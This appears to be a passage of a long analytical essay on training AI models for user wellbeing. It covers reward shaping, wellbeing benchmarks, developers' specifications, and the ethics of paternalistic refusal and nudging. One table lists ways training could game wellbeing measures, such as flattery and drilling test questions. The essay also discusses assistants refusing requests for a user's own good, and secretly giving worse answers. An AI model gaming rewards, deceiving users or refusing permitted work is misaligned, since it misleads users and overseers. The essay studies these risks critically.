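| Hint: she takes the test | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 + 0 − 9 = 1.0 |
| Answer: she gets the code | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3 |
| Answer: she hands it in | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 |
| Answer: she takes the test | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 2 = 0.0 |

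Without shaping, the hint is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the answer 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, but the assistant learns nothing until the test. With shaping, the first step already favours the hint. The totals are

Hint: 1.4 + 0.9 × 2.1 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 4.1

Answer: −1.3 + 0.9 × (−1.2) + 0.81 × 0.0 = −2.38

Both totals are exactly 4 lower than before, so the hint still wins by 6.48. This is no accident. If we call the four potentials along either path Φ₀ to Φ₃, the three additions come to

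(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The middle potentials cancel out. Φ₃ is 0 because the test is over, so only −Φ₀ remains. Φ₀ is the same whatever the assistant does next, so subtracting it can't change which option is best.

Even a badly chosen potential doesn't change how the policies rank. If the developer wrongly gave the situations after the answer a potential of 9 each, the first step would earn 4.1 and look better than the hint. But the next two steps would earn −0.9 and −7, and the discounted total would still be −2.38. A bad potential can slow training down, though, and a developer who stopped too early might end up with the wrong assistant.

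A plain bonus for every hint has no such guarantee. The assistant could collect it twenty times by splitting one useful hint into twenty useless ones. So developers who simply add scores for need support to the reward have chosen a new target, and they need to be sure they want it.

Developers also can't use shaping to find out which conception of wellbeing is right. Suppose a developer cares only about how pleasant the student's week is, and so sets the final reward at 3 after the hint and 8 after the answer. With the potentials in the table, the hint now totals −1.57 and the answer 2.48, so the assistant will learn to give her the answer. The two developers differ only in the final reward, which a person has to set before training begins.

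### Tests that use no real users

Developers need to test an assistant before they release it. Researchers have built several tests of an assistant's effect on wellbeing, most of which involve no real users.

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) comes closest to testing need support. In this study, language models played seven people, each with a specified personality, who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Each simulated person talked to four assistants, for 28 conversations in total. Another model, GPT-5.4, then filled in the life scale of TENS, the questionnaire on how a technology affects people's needs, using scores from 1 to 7. "Net support" is the average score for support minus the average score for frustration.

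| Assistant | Net need support | Words per reply | Words for each word from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.16 | 276 | 1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.14 | 354 | 1.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.52 | 313 | 1.84 |
| Mistral Medium | 1.73 | 587 | 3.26 |

All four assistants talked more than the person they were meant to help, although people in acute distress can take in little at once. They also tended to propose solutions before exploring the situation. A developer could correct both problems.

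The need scores are harder to interpret. The life scale is meant to measure a product's effect on someone's life, but these simulated people had no life outside one conversation, so the judge could only estimate what the effect might be. The judge's ratings showed clear differences in how the assistants behaved but no reliable difference in how much better the simulated people felt, though a test with only seven of them could easily have missed one. Fonseca and colleagues warn against treating the scores as measurements of human feelings. They have not yet compared the scores with clinical psychologists' judgements, and nobody has checked them against what happened to real carers. All four assistants are also old by late-2026 standards.

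The Flourishing AI Benchmark covers much more of life. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, tested models with 1,229 questions on seven topics and used language models as judges. Six topics closely match those in VanderWeele's questionnaire, and the seventh is faith and spirituality. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven topic scores (the seventh root of their product), so a high score on one topic makes up for less of a low score on another than it would in an ordinary average. A model that scored 90 on six topics and 30 on the other would get about 77, compared with 81 for an ordinary average.

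This formula reflects a view about what makes a life good. Nussbaum would welcome the penalty for imbalance, but an atheist might wonder why faith counts for as much as mental and physical health together. Hilliard and colleagues say that they measure how well models contribute to a person's flourishing, but what they grade is the models' answers. A model can give excellent advice about debt to someone who never follows it. To support their claim, they would have to show that people who use high-scoring models do better than people who use low-scoring ones.

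HumaneBench tests how easily a model can be made to stop protecting users' wellbeing. Its maker, Building Humane Technology, gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. The group tested each model with no special instructions, with instructions to prioritize humane principles, and with instructions to disregard users' wellbeing. ForkLog reports that the models behaved acceptably by default, but that 67% became harmful when told to ignore people's interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave acceptably under that instruction.

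This matters because a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model could give the model instructions like these. But Rumage (2025) also describes most of the chatbots as safe by default, so the 67% doesn't show how often ordinary users are harmed. Three models judged the replies, and two of them, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were among the four that held up. They may have earned their scores, but a judge from another developer would be more convincing. Like the Flourishing AI Benchmark, HumaneBench scores replies, so its results also need to be checked against how people's lives go.

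A newer project, ImpactBench, improves on single-prompt tests by using longer conversations. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* reports that the team tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated adults and teenagers and had human experts review the results. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, it looks for behaviours meant to cover risks that other tests miss, including lost skills and over-reliance. Although expert review can show that the judges labelled a behaviour correctly, showing that the behaviour makes people lose skills requires a study of real users.

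Developers' own tests have the same limit. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. That large improvement may well have helped people, but the figure doesn't measure how many.

All these tests are still worth running. They are fast, they put nobody at risk, and a developer can repeat them after every update to see whether the assistant has started to agree with people more. A researcher could make them much more informative by scoring the assistants used in a trial, then checking whether the scores predicted how participants were doing months later.

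### What the developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave, and both reject momentary approval as the goal. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), asks Claude to consider a user's immediate wishes, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Considering wellbeing includes giving weight to the user's long-term flourishing. The document also tells Claude to avoid flattering people or encouraging them to use or rely on Claude more than is good for them.

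Their test for reliance is whether the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". They note that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson, but that the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. Our student's situation is almost the same. If she told Claude in September that she wanted to learn, it should not simply finish her exercises in October. If she never mentioned it, Claude has to infer whether she wants to learn, or ask her.

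OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five main values, two of which directly concern wellbeing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting "human agency" as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. "Care" includes paying attention to people's circumstances and doing work they can rely on.

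Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes OpenAI's observation that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The assistant may raise this and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. If the man who fell out with his brother asked for such an email, the assistant could ask what he hopes it will achieve, but would still write it if he wanted it.

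Both companies therefore come closest to the version of the desire view based on what a person wants on reflection. OpenAI puts more emphasis on not guessing. Askell and colleagues are more willing to name things that are good for people, such as growth and real connection with others, which brings them closer to a eudaimonic account. They also want people to leave a conversation feeling better off, but the trials of warm and sycophantic assistants show that people can easily feel this way without any lasting benefit. Mowshowitz sees a broader difference, with OpenAI relying mainly on principles and rules and Anthropic emphasising character. He regrets that OpenAI removed an instruction to love humanity, which the company had treated as a matter of style.

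OpenAI has published a test of whether its models follow its Model Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts covering an earlier version of the Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution that the prompts are mostly simple and that the totals don't weight cases by importance. The test measures whether an assistant does what OpenAI asks, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the assistant is good for users unless OpenAI asked for the right things.

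### How training could game each measure

Any of these measures may stop working once developers train on it (Goodhart's law). For each measure, the table gives one way training could raise the score without helping anyone, and a check that might detect it.

| Measure used as the reward | What the assistant could learn to do | A check that might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | End every conversation with a compliment | Ask about mood at random times during the following week |
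| Life satisfaction | Talk people out of their ambitions | Ask whether they would want their standards lowered in this way |
| Eudaimonic questionnaires | Tell people how much they have grown | Ask friends, or test what people can do |
| Need satisfaction | Praise work that it did itself, and act like a friend | Test skills without the assistant, and count meetings with other people |
| Fulfilled desires | Suggest goals that are easy to reach | Return to the goals that people wrote down before they started |
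| Need support, scored by a judge | Use phrases that the judge likes | Compare the scores with users' later lives |
| A skills test | Drill people on the test questions | Set a new kind of problem |

One approach is to use several measures of wellbeing at once. *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, by amandango, proposes asking people after each interaction how they feel, whether they feel more able to make their own choices, and how far they achieved what they were trying to do. It argues that since nobody knows which theory of wellbeing is correct, a group of measures can cover the weaknesses of any single measure.

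Using several measures works only if they have different weaknesses. All the questions on the dashboard ask for a person's own opinion just after an interaction, so a reply that makes the person feel clever could raise every score. Flattery would be much less likely to improve a mood rating, a supervised test score and a friend's report all at once.

Developers also have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a new version raises mood by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers tested competence by 0.2. The average is a gain of 0.05, so a developer who looked only at the average would release the new version. If the developer instead set a limit for each measure, such as no loss greater than 0.1, the new version would be rejected. Anderson and colleagues favour this kind of approach, with separate targets for support, truthfulness and agency and firm limits on failures such as manipulation.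 But someone still has to choose the limits, and a strict limit on bad moods might rule out honest advice.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, point out a further difficulty, which is that wellbeing changes slowly while developers adjust their systems quickly. By the time a survey shows that people have become less satisfied with their lives, the company may have replaced the assistant several times. It may also be impossible to tell whether the assistant was responsible.

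The best compromise is probably to train on quick signals, including need support, and to keep the slower measures out of training. An assistant can't learn to game a supervised test that doesn't affect its reward. Developers could still game it by trying twenty versions and releasing the one that happened to score best, so they should use new questions and participants for the final check.

### A trial of two assistants

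A trial could compare training for need support with training for approval. A developer would train two assistants from the same model, using the same amount of computing power. One would learn from ordinary comparisons of which reply people prefer. The other would learn from judges who knew the user's stated goals and chose the reply that better supported her needs. The developer should keep the assistants' replies equally accurate and similar in length, so that these differences don't decide the result.

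Researchers would recruit adults who already use assistants for study, work or personal decisions, and randomly assign each of them one of the two assistants for six months. A third group would go without an assistant, at least for the first few weeks, to show whether either one was better than none. Some people in the third group would surely use an assistant anyway, so the researchers would need usage records as well as promises to abstain.

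Before they started, everyone would write down what they wanted from the next six months. The researchers would then measure

- mood, at random moments in one week of each month;
- life satisfaction, before any question that mentions AI;
- need satisfaction and frustration, with the general questionnaire;
- progress towards the goals that people wrote down at the start;
- tested competence, under supervision and without an assistant, for those who were trying to learn something;
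- time spent with other people, checked where possible with a friend.

They would also record every thumbs-up but not count it as a benefit. If the approval-trained assistant received more thumbs-ups and its users did no better on any other measure, that would be the clearest evidence yet that approval is the wrong target.

The trial would have to start with about 1,960 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations if a fifth later dropped out. If participants had half their conversations with another assistant, the difference might shrink to 0.05, and the trial would need four times as many people. A trial that measured skills would need only about 216 learners per group to detect an effect as large as the 0.27 that Contractor and Reyes found.

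The researchers should say in advance what would count as success. For example, they might require the need-trained assistant to improve need satisfaction and tested competence, and to be no more than 0.1 standard deviations worse for mood or life satisfaction. If it raised people's scores on the needs questionnaire but not on the skills test, they should suspect that it had only made people feel capable. If it raised skills but lowered mood, a hedonist and a perfectionist would disagree about whether it had made people better off, and a larger trial would not settle the disagreement.

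Random assignment by itself also doesn't show how well the assistant would work if people could choose it. People who would choose a coach may benefit from one more than people who wouldn't. The researchers could therefore ask everyone beforehand which role they would pick, then assign the assistants at random whatever they answered. If the need-trained assistant helped only those who had picked a coach, that would be a good reason to make it optional. If it helped our student, who wouldn't have picked one, an opt-in mode would miss some of the people it could help.

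## Who may decide what is good for the user

Evidence that a different kind of help would be better for a user doesn't show that anyone may give it to her in place of what she asked for. Suppose the trial of two assistants showed that people like the programming student learned more with a coach and were no less happy, although they would never have picked one. The developer could then make the coach everyone's standard assistant, but the student would still be an adult who had asked for finished code.

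### The case for neutrality

Some political philosophers think that governments should stay neutral between conceptions of the good life. One can adapt their argument to developers:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what is good for a person.
2. An assistant with a vast public influences a great many lives.
3. Anyone with so much influence should not promote a conception of wellbeing that reasonable people reject.
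4. An assistant that serves its users' wishes promotes no such conception.
5. So developers should build assistants that serve users' wishes.

People disagree about wellbeing. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, reanalysed data from 61 countries on how satisfied with life people think it ideal to be. They conclude that maximizing happiness is mainly an ideal of Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic societies. They quote a Japanese man who, when a researcher asked whether he was happy, answered that he had never thought about it. But someone who wants only moderate satisfaction may still agree that health and friends are good for him. The philosopher Gil Hersch, in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, argues that people disagree less about wellbeing when they have to choose policies than when they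 try to define it. People probably also disagree less about what an assistant should do, since no theory of wellbeing implies that it should ignore a user's fever. They do disagree, however, about the student's exercises.

The premise about influence is weaker for a company than for a state, because a state can imprison people, while anyone can close an assistant. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) nevertheless applies the principle to private developers. A gym may promote fitness, and a monastery may promote prayer, because people join them knowing what they promote. Someone who opens a general assistant to fix a spreadsheet hasn't chosen it for what it promotes. The premise therefore gives the maker of a general assistant more reason for caution than it gives the maker of an assistant advertised as a coach.

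It is less obvious why promoting a sound view of the good would wrong anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out the usual answer, that people can act on reasons, so respecting them means justifying what we do to them on grounds they share. Critics reply that this confuses respect for a person with respect for her current opinions. People can revise their opinions, and someone who openly gives them reasons to do so treats them as rational. Nussbaum answers that some beliefs are so deeply part of a person's search for meaning that official contempt for them marks her as a lesser citizen. Her answer is convincing about religion, so an assistant shouldn't tell a nun that she is wasting her life. It is much less convincing about the student's habit of having the assistant write her loops, so the assistant may tell her that she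 hasn't yet written one herself.

A critic could object that the premise about wishes already assumes a conception of wellbeing, the desire theory. A developer can reply that people have the right to run their own lives, whether or not getting what they want is good for them. A hedonist could accept this too, because it is a claim about authority rather than wellbeing. But it doesn't make the assistant neutral. If in September the student wanted to learn programming, and tonight the student wants finished code, the developer has to decide which wish to serve. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues similarly that even inaction can favour one side in politics, and concludes that developers can only approximate neutrality.

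Philosophers who write about government policy have the same difficulty. Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose that policies should promote whatever people themselves value as part of their own wellbeing. Hersch objects in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that, without a theory of wellbeing, they cannot tell when people are right about what is good for them, or separate these values from others, such as concern for strangers. Haybron and Tiberius could reply that they defer to people out of respect, not because people are usually right, but they would still need a way to tell the two kinds of values apart.

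Hersch prefers a compromise that takes one central commitment from each family of theories. He compares it to three friends who like basketball, tennis and relay racing and settle on volleyball, which has a ball, a team and no physical contact. On his account, wellbeing consists of experiences that the person endorses and that are of something real. An assistant that adopted this account would value the student's evenings with her friends but not her mistaken feeling that she can program. A desire theorist would object that, on this account, a son's safe arrival home does nothing for his mother unless she hears of it.

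### What paternalism is

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one person acts paternalistically towards another if he interferes with her freedom or autonomy without her consent, and only because he thinks it will be good for her. "Autonomy" here includes her right to make her own decisions as well as her acting willingly.

A refusal is paternalistic only if it meets all three conditions. If the student asked the assistant in September to stop her from copying, it has her consent to refuse in October, at least until she changes her mind, so the refusal isn't paternalistic. If the assistant refuses because the course forbids copied work, it acts for the sake of her teacher and classmates, so that refusal isn't paternalistic either.

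Paternalists disagree about when to interfere. If a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, to use Mill's example, a soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, while a hard paternalist might stop him even if he does. Paternalists also disagree about whether to correct people's ends as well as their means. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he expects to float, but not one who jumps because he values spontaneity, while a strong paternalist might restrain both. Even a weak paternalist could object to the student's copying if she wants to learn, because copying defeats her own aim. Only a strong paternalist could object if she just wants to pass and copying will get her through.

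### Refusing, arguing, nudging and deceiving

If the assistant refuses, for the student's own good, to finish the loop, it may not be interfering with her freedom, since nobody owes her finished homework. So it isn't clear that the refusal is paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about a father who thinks one of his children is bad with money and leaves that child's share in the care of a sibling, since the child had no legal claim to it. Even so, a refusal treats the student as unfit to plan her own evenings. Under the model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), an assistant would make the risks clear and then respect her choice, because she is the one who has to live with it.

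Arguing back is different because it doesn't interfere with her choice. The assistant might tell her that she has never written a loop herself and that the exam will require one, and she can answer this or ignore it. But if the assistant made the same argument every night before handing over the code, she would have to sit through a lecture each time to get the help she chose.

If the assistant offers the student a hint first, it sets a default, which she gets unless she asks for something else. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this a nudge, because it predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. In their best-known example, a cafeteria puts the healthy food at eye level. The manager has to put something there, and the assistant likewise has to respond somehow when the student pastes in an exercise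 and types "help".

Defaults have more influence than they appear to. Employees save more for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically, even though they can easily opt out. Critics object that such nudges exploit people's inertia instead of giving them reasons. The assistant can meet much of this criticism by telling the student that it gives hints first, why it does so, and how to get the whole answer. A default can still work when it is disclosed. In a study of end-of-life care, a default had as much effect when researchers told people that they had chosen it because defaults usually work. But giving the student a hint when she has explicitly asked for finished code partly refuses her request, so the default should apply only when she hasn't said whether she wants hints or the whole answer.

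Asking her once what she wants from the course restricts her even less. But Sunstein points out in *Choosing Not to Choose* that people often want to leave a decision to someone they trust, and that insisting they decide for themselves can itself be paternalistic. So she should be able to skip the question, and the assistant shouldn't ask it again the next evening.

The assistant could also quietly give her worse answers so that she would learn by finding the mistakes. This would be wrong even if it taught her more than hints do, because she believes she is getting its best work and so has no chance to object or go elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a hidden influence limits a person's autonomy if she would reject it once she knew about it, and it would then stop working. Secret mistakes fit this description. Even if some doctors are justified in prescribing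 placebos, which may leave patients better off, the assistant isn't justified in deceiving her, because it could give her honest hints instead.

### Following people's considered goals

A developer might have the assistant serve the goals that people hold on reflection, not just their latest requests. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, argue that an AI system truly assists someone only if it helps her advance the plans and projects that matter to her, not just reach a trivial goal. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, similarly hopes that AI "choice engines" would supply missing information and correct biases that lead people to harm their future selves, while leaving the final choice to the user. He warns that a self-interested designer could exploit the same biases.

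Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Liberals have defended free choice partly by arguing that the chooser knows best, and that argument fails if an AI knows better. People might then keep the right to choose but gradually stop using it. Scaltsas, in *Reconceiving 'Wellbeing' in AI Governance*, thinks this would reduce wellbeing itself, because on an Aristotelian view wellbeing includes making one's own choices. He thinks an AI that decided for everyone could offer people prosperity, by which he means health care, education and work, but not wellbeing.

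The best reply is that an assistant can help people choose without choosing for them. Sharma and colleagues looked in conversations for behaviours such as asking what matters most to the user and declining to make the decision. This approach is worth the time for someone thinking of ending a marriage, though someone buying a train ticket would find it tiresome.

### Supporting what most lives require

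A developer can also defend need support by appealing to primary goods, which Rawls argued are useful to people whatever else they want. Hersch discusses Sam Wren-Lewis's proposal to count psychological wellbeing among these goods. Autonomy, competence and relatedness could likewise be useful to people with aims as different as those of a nun, a banker or a father of five.

Hersch objects that Wren-Lewis's account covers only psychological goods, and only as means, so it isn't an account of wellbeing as a whole. That is a serious problem for a government dividing its budget between health and defence, but less so for a developer who needs a working target. The developer still has to decide how much support to give, since a hermit wants less company than most people. London and Heidari sensibly suggest that people have a claim to a basic minimum in each area of life and should set their own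 priorities beyond it.

A more practical objection is that people resist pressure. When they feel that someone is taking a choice away, they tend to want it more, which psychologists call reactance. A man whose assistant tells him for the third time to ring his brother may put off the call to show that he makes his own decisions. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that overly restrictive replies lead people to disengage or find a way round them. An assistant that pressed people to see their friends could therefore frustrate their autonomy and leave them just as lonely.

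But an assistant that also supported users' autonomy would make the suggestion and then drop the subject. Some people will resist even that, and a developer could estimate how many by randomly varying how often the assistant makes suggestions and counting the people who switch it off.

### Letting users and communities write the target

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., May 2026) proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing, in forms that users and communities define for themselves. The team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper compares an assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whose judgement people seek but who leaves the final decision to the client. It favours "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to bring her actions into line with her deeper goals, and opposes "technocratic imposition", in which someone else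 defines or enforces those goals. On this view, the student may choose an assistant that coaches her or one that simply does as she says, but a company may not choose the coach for her.

To make this possible, Laukkonen and colleagues would separate a model's abilities from the values that guide it. Other organisations would write sets of values, and people would add the set they wanted to a general model. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online community might decide how strict the assistants in its forum should be. The public could also help write the basic rules. In one project with Anthropic, about a thousand people drafted principles, and the model trained on them showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests.

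However, most people will never write or buy a set of values, so the company that sets the default will still decide for most of its users. Those who do choose may pick the package they find most flattering, which would bring back the problem of relying on approval. A community can also be as overbearing as a company. The homeschooling package, for example, follows the parent's idea of what is good for the child, who can't cancel it.

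Laukkonen and colleagues have a partial answer. They want people to be free to leave a group, or to copy its rules and change them, and they want independent auditors to check that a product upholds the values it advertises. An auditor might well find that a "personal growth" package only compliments its users. These measures wouldn't remove the default, but a company could limit it to widely shared goods, publish it, and ask a representative group of users to revise it.

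The claim that any central attempt to define the good life inevitably ends in paternalism or authoritarianism is too strong. There is reason to worry, since Chinese law requires AI systems to conform to "core socialist values". But a city that pays for a library, for example, promotes reading without making anyone read.

### Only avoiding harm

A developer who finds it presumptuous to decide what is good for users might train the assistant only to avoid harm. People agree more readily about what is bad for them than about what is best, and Laukkonen and colleagues accept that success is easier to define when the aim is to avoid harm.

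Nobody can identify harms without some view of what is good. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that developers' ideas of what is harmful, helpful and honest rest on assumptions that correlate strongly with liberal moral principles. Developers also have to decide whose harm counts. Mill would let governments coerce people only to prevent harm to others, while the philosopher Joseph Raz would include harm to oneself. And hedonists and perfectionists disagree about whether spending a year without learning to program harms the student.

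A defender can limit the rule to severe harms, such as death and serious injury, which are bad on nearly every view. The rule is then much easier to justify, but it doesn't apply to most conversations. The assistant still has to answer the student, and if its developer gives it no other aim, preference training will teach it to seek her momentary approval.

### Hard cases

Mill thought that anyone who interferes with an adult of sound mind has to justify it, but that with a child, the burden of proof falls on whoever objects to interfering. So an assistant may give a ten-year-old hints with her homework even if she demands the answers. It is harder to say who should decide for her. Her parents have a better claim than a company does, but she also has an interest in being able to choose her own life later. A homeschooling package may teach her parents' religion, but it shouldn't hide from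 her that other people believe something else. If she asks at sixteen how people leave that religion, the assistant should answer honestly.

An adult who normally makes his own decisions may be in no state to do so on the night his wife leaves him. *Adaptive Capitulation* treats vulnerability as something that arises in a situation, not as a fixed trait, so an assistant can't permanently classify users as vulnerable or not. If this man hints at suicide and asks which of his tablets are dangerous, the assistant should withhold the answer, say why, and help him reach someone.

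The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a justification for short interventions that doesn't depend on any one theory of wellbeing. We all know that we could become depressed, so we would agree to such an intervention in advance. This justifies only what we would agree to, and few of us would agree to an assistant that answered every mention of grief with a helpline number, or that still treated a user as fragile a year later.

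Other people knowingly prefer comfort to growth. Suppose a nurse comes home from night shifts and has an assistant write her letters, plan her meals and pick undemanding films. She knows she is learning nothing and doesn't mind. A weak paternalist has no reason to interfere, because the nurse has made no mistake about the facts. A perfectionist may think she would be better off learning Italian, and may be right. But Mill thought that a person's way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, not because it is best in itself. The assistant could mention evening classes once, and again if her shifts change.

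Comfort becomes more worrying when it threatens a person's ability to choose. Mill would not allow people to sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up the freedom that is the reason for leaving them alone. Letting an assistant plan one's meals is nothing like this, but letting it make every decision for years comes a little closer. In that case the assistant would be justified in warning the user more persistently, though hardly in refusing to help.

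When a user's gain is someone else's loss, paternalism is no longer the issue. If a man wants help persuading his confused aunt to leave him her house, the assistant should refuse for her sake, even if the house would be very good for him. But many conflicts of interest are legitimate. If two people apply for the same job, an assistant can help each make the best honest case. This is less fair if only one can afford a good assistant, and Laukkonen and colleagues warn that models will tend to serve the economically powerful unless developers take care to prevent it. An assistant can't correct this inequality in a single conversation, but it can refuse to lie about the other applicant.

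The student's arrangement may also harm other people. If her teacher grades on a curve, each exercise the assistant finishes for her may lower the marks of classmates who did their own. The assistant could point this out, or refuse to help her break the course rules, without claiming to know what is good for her.
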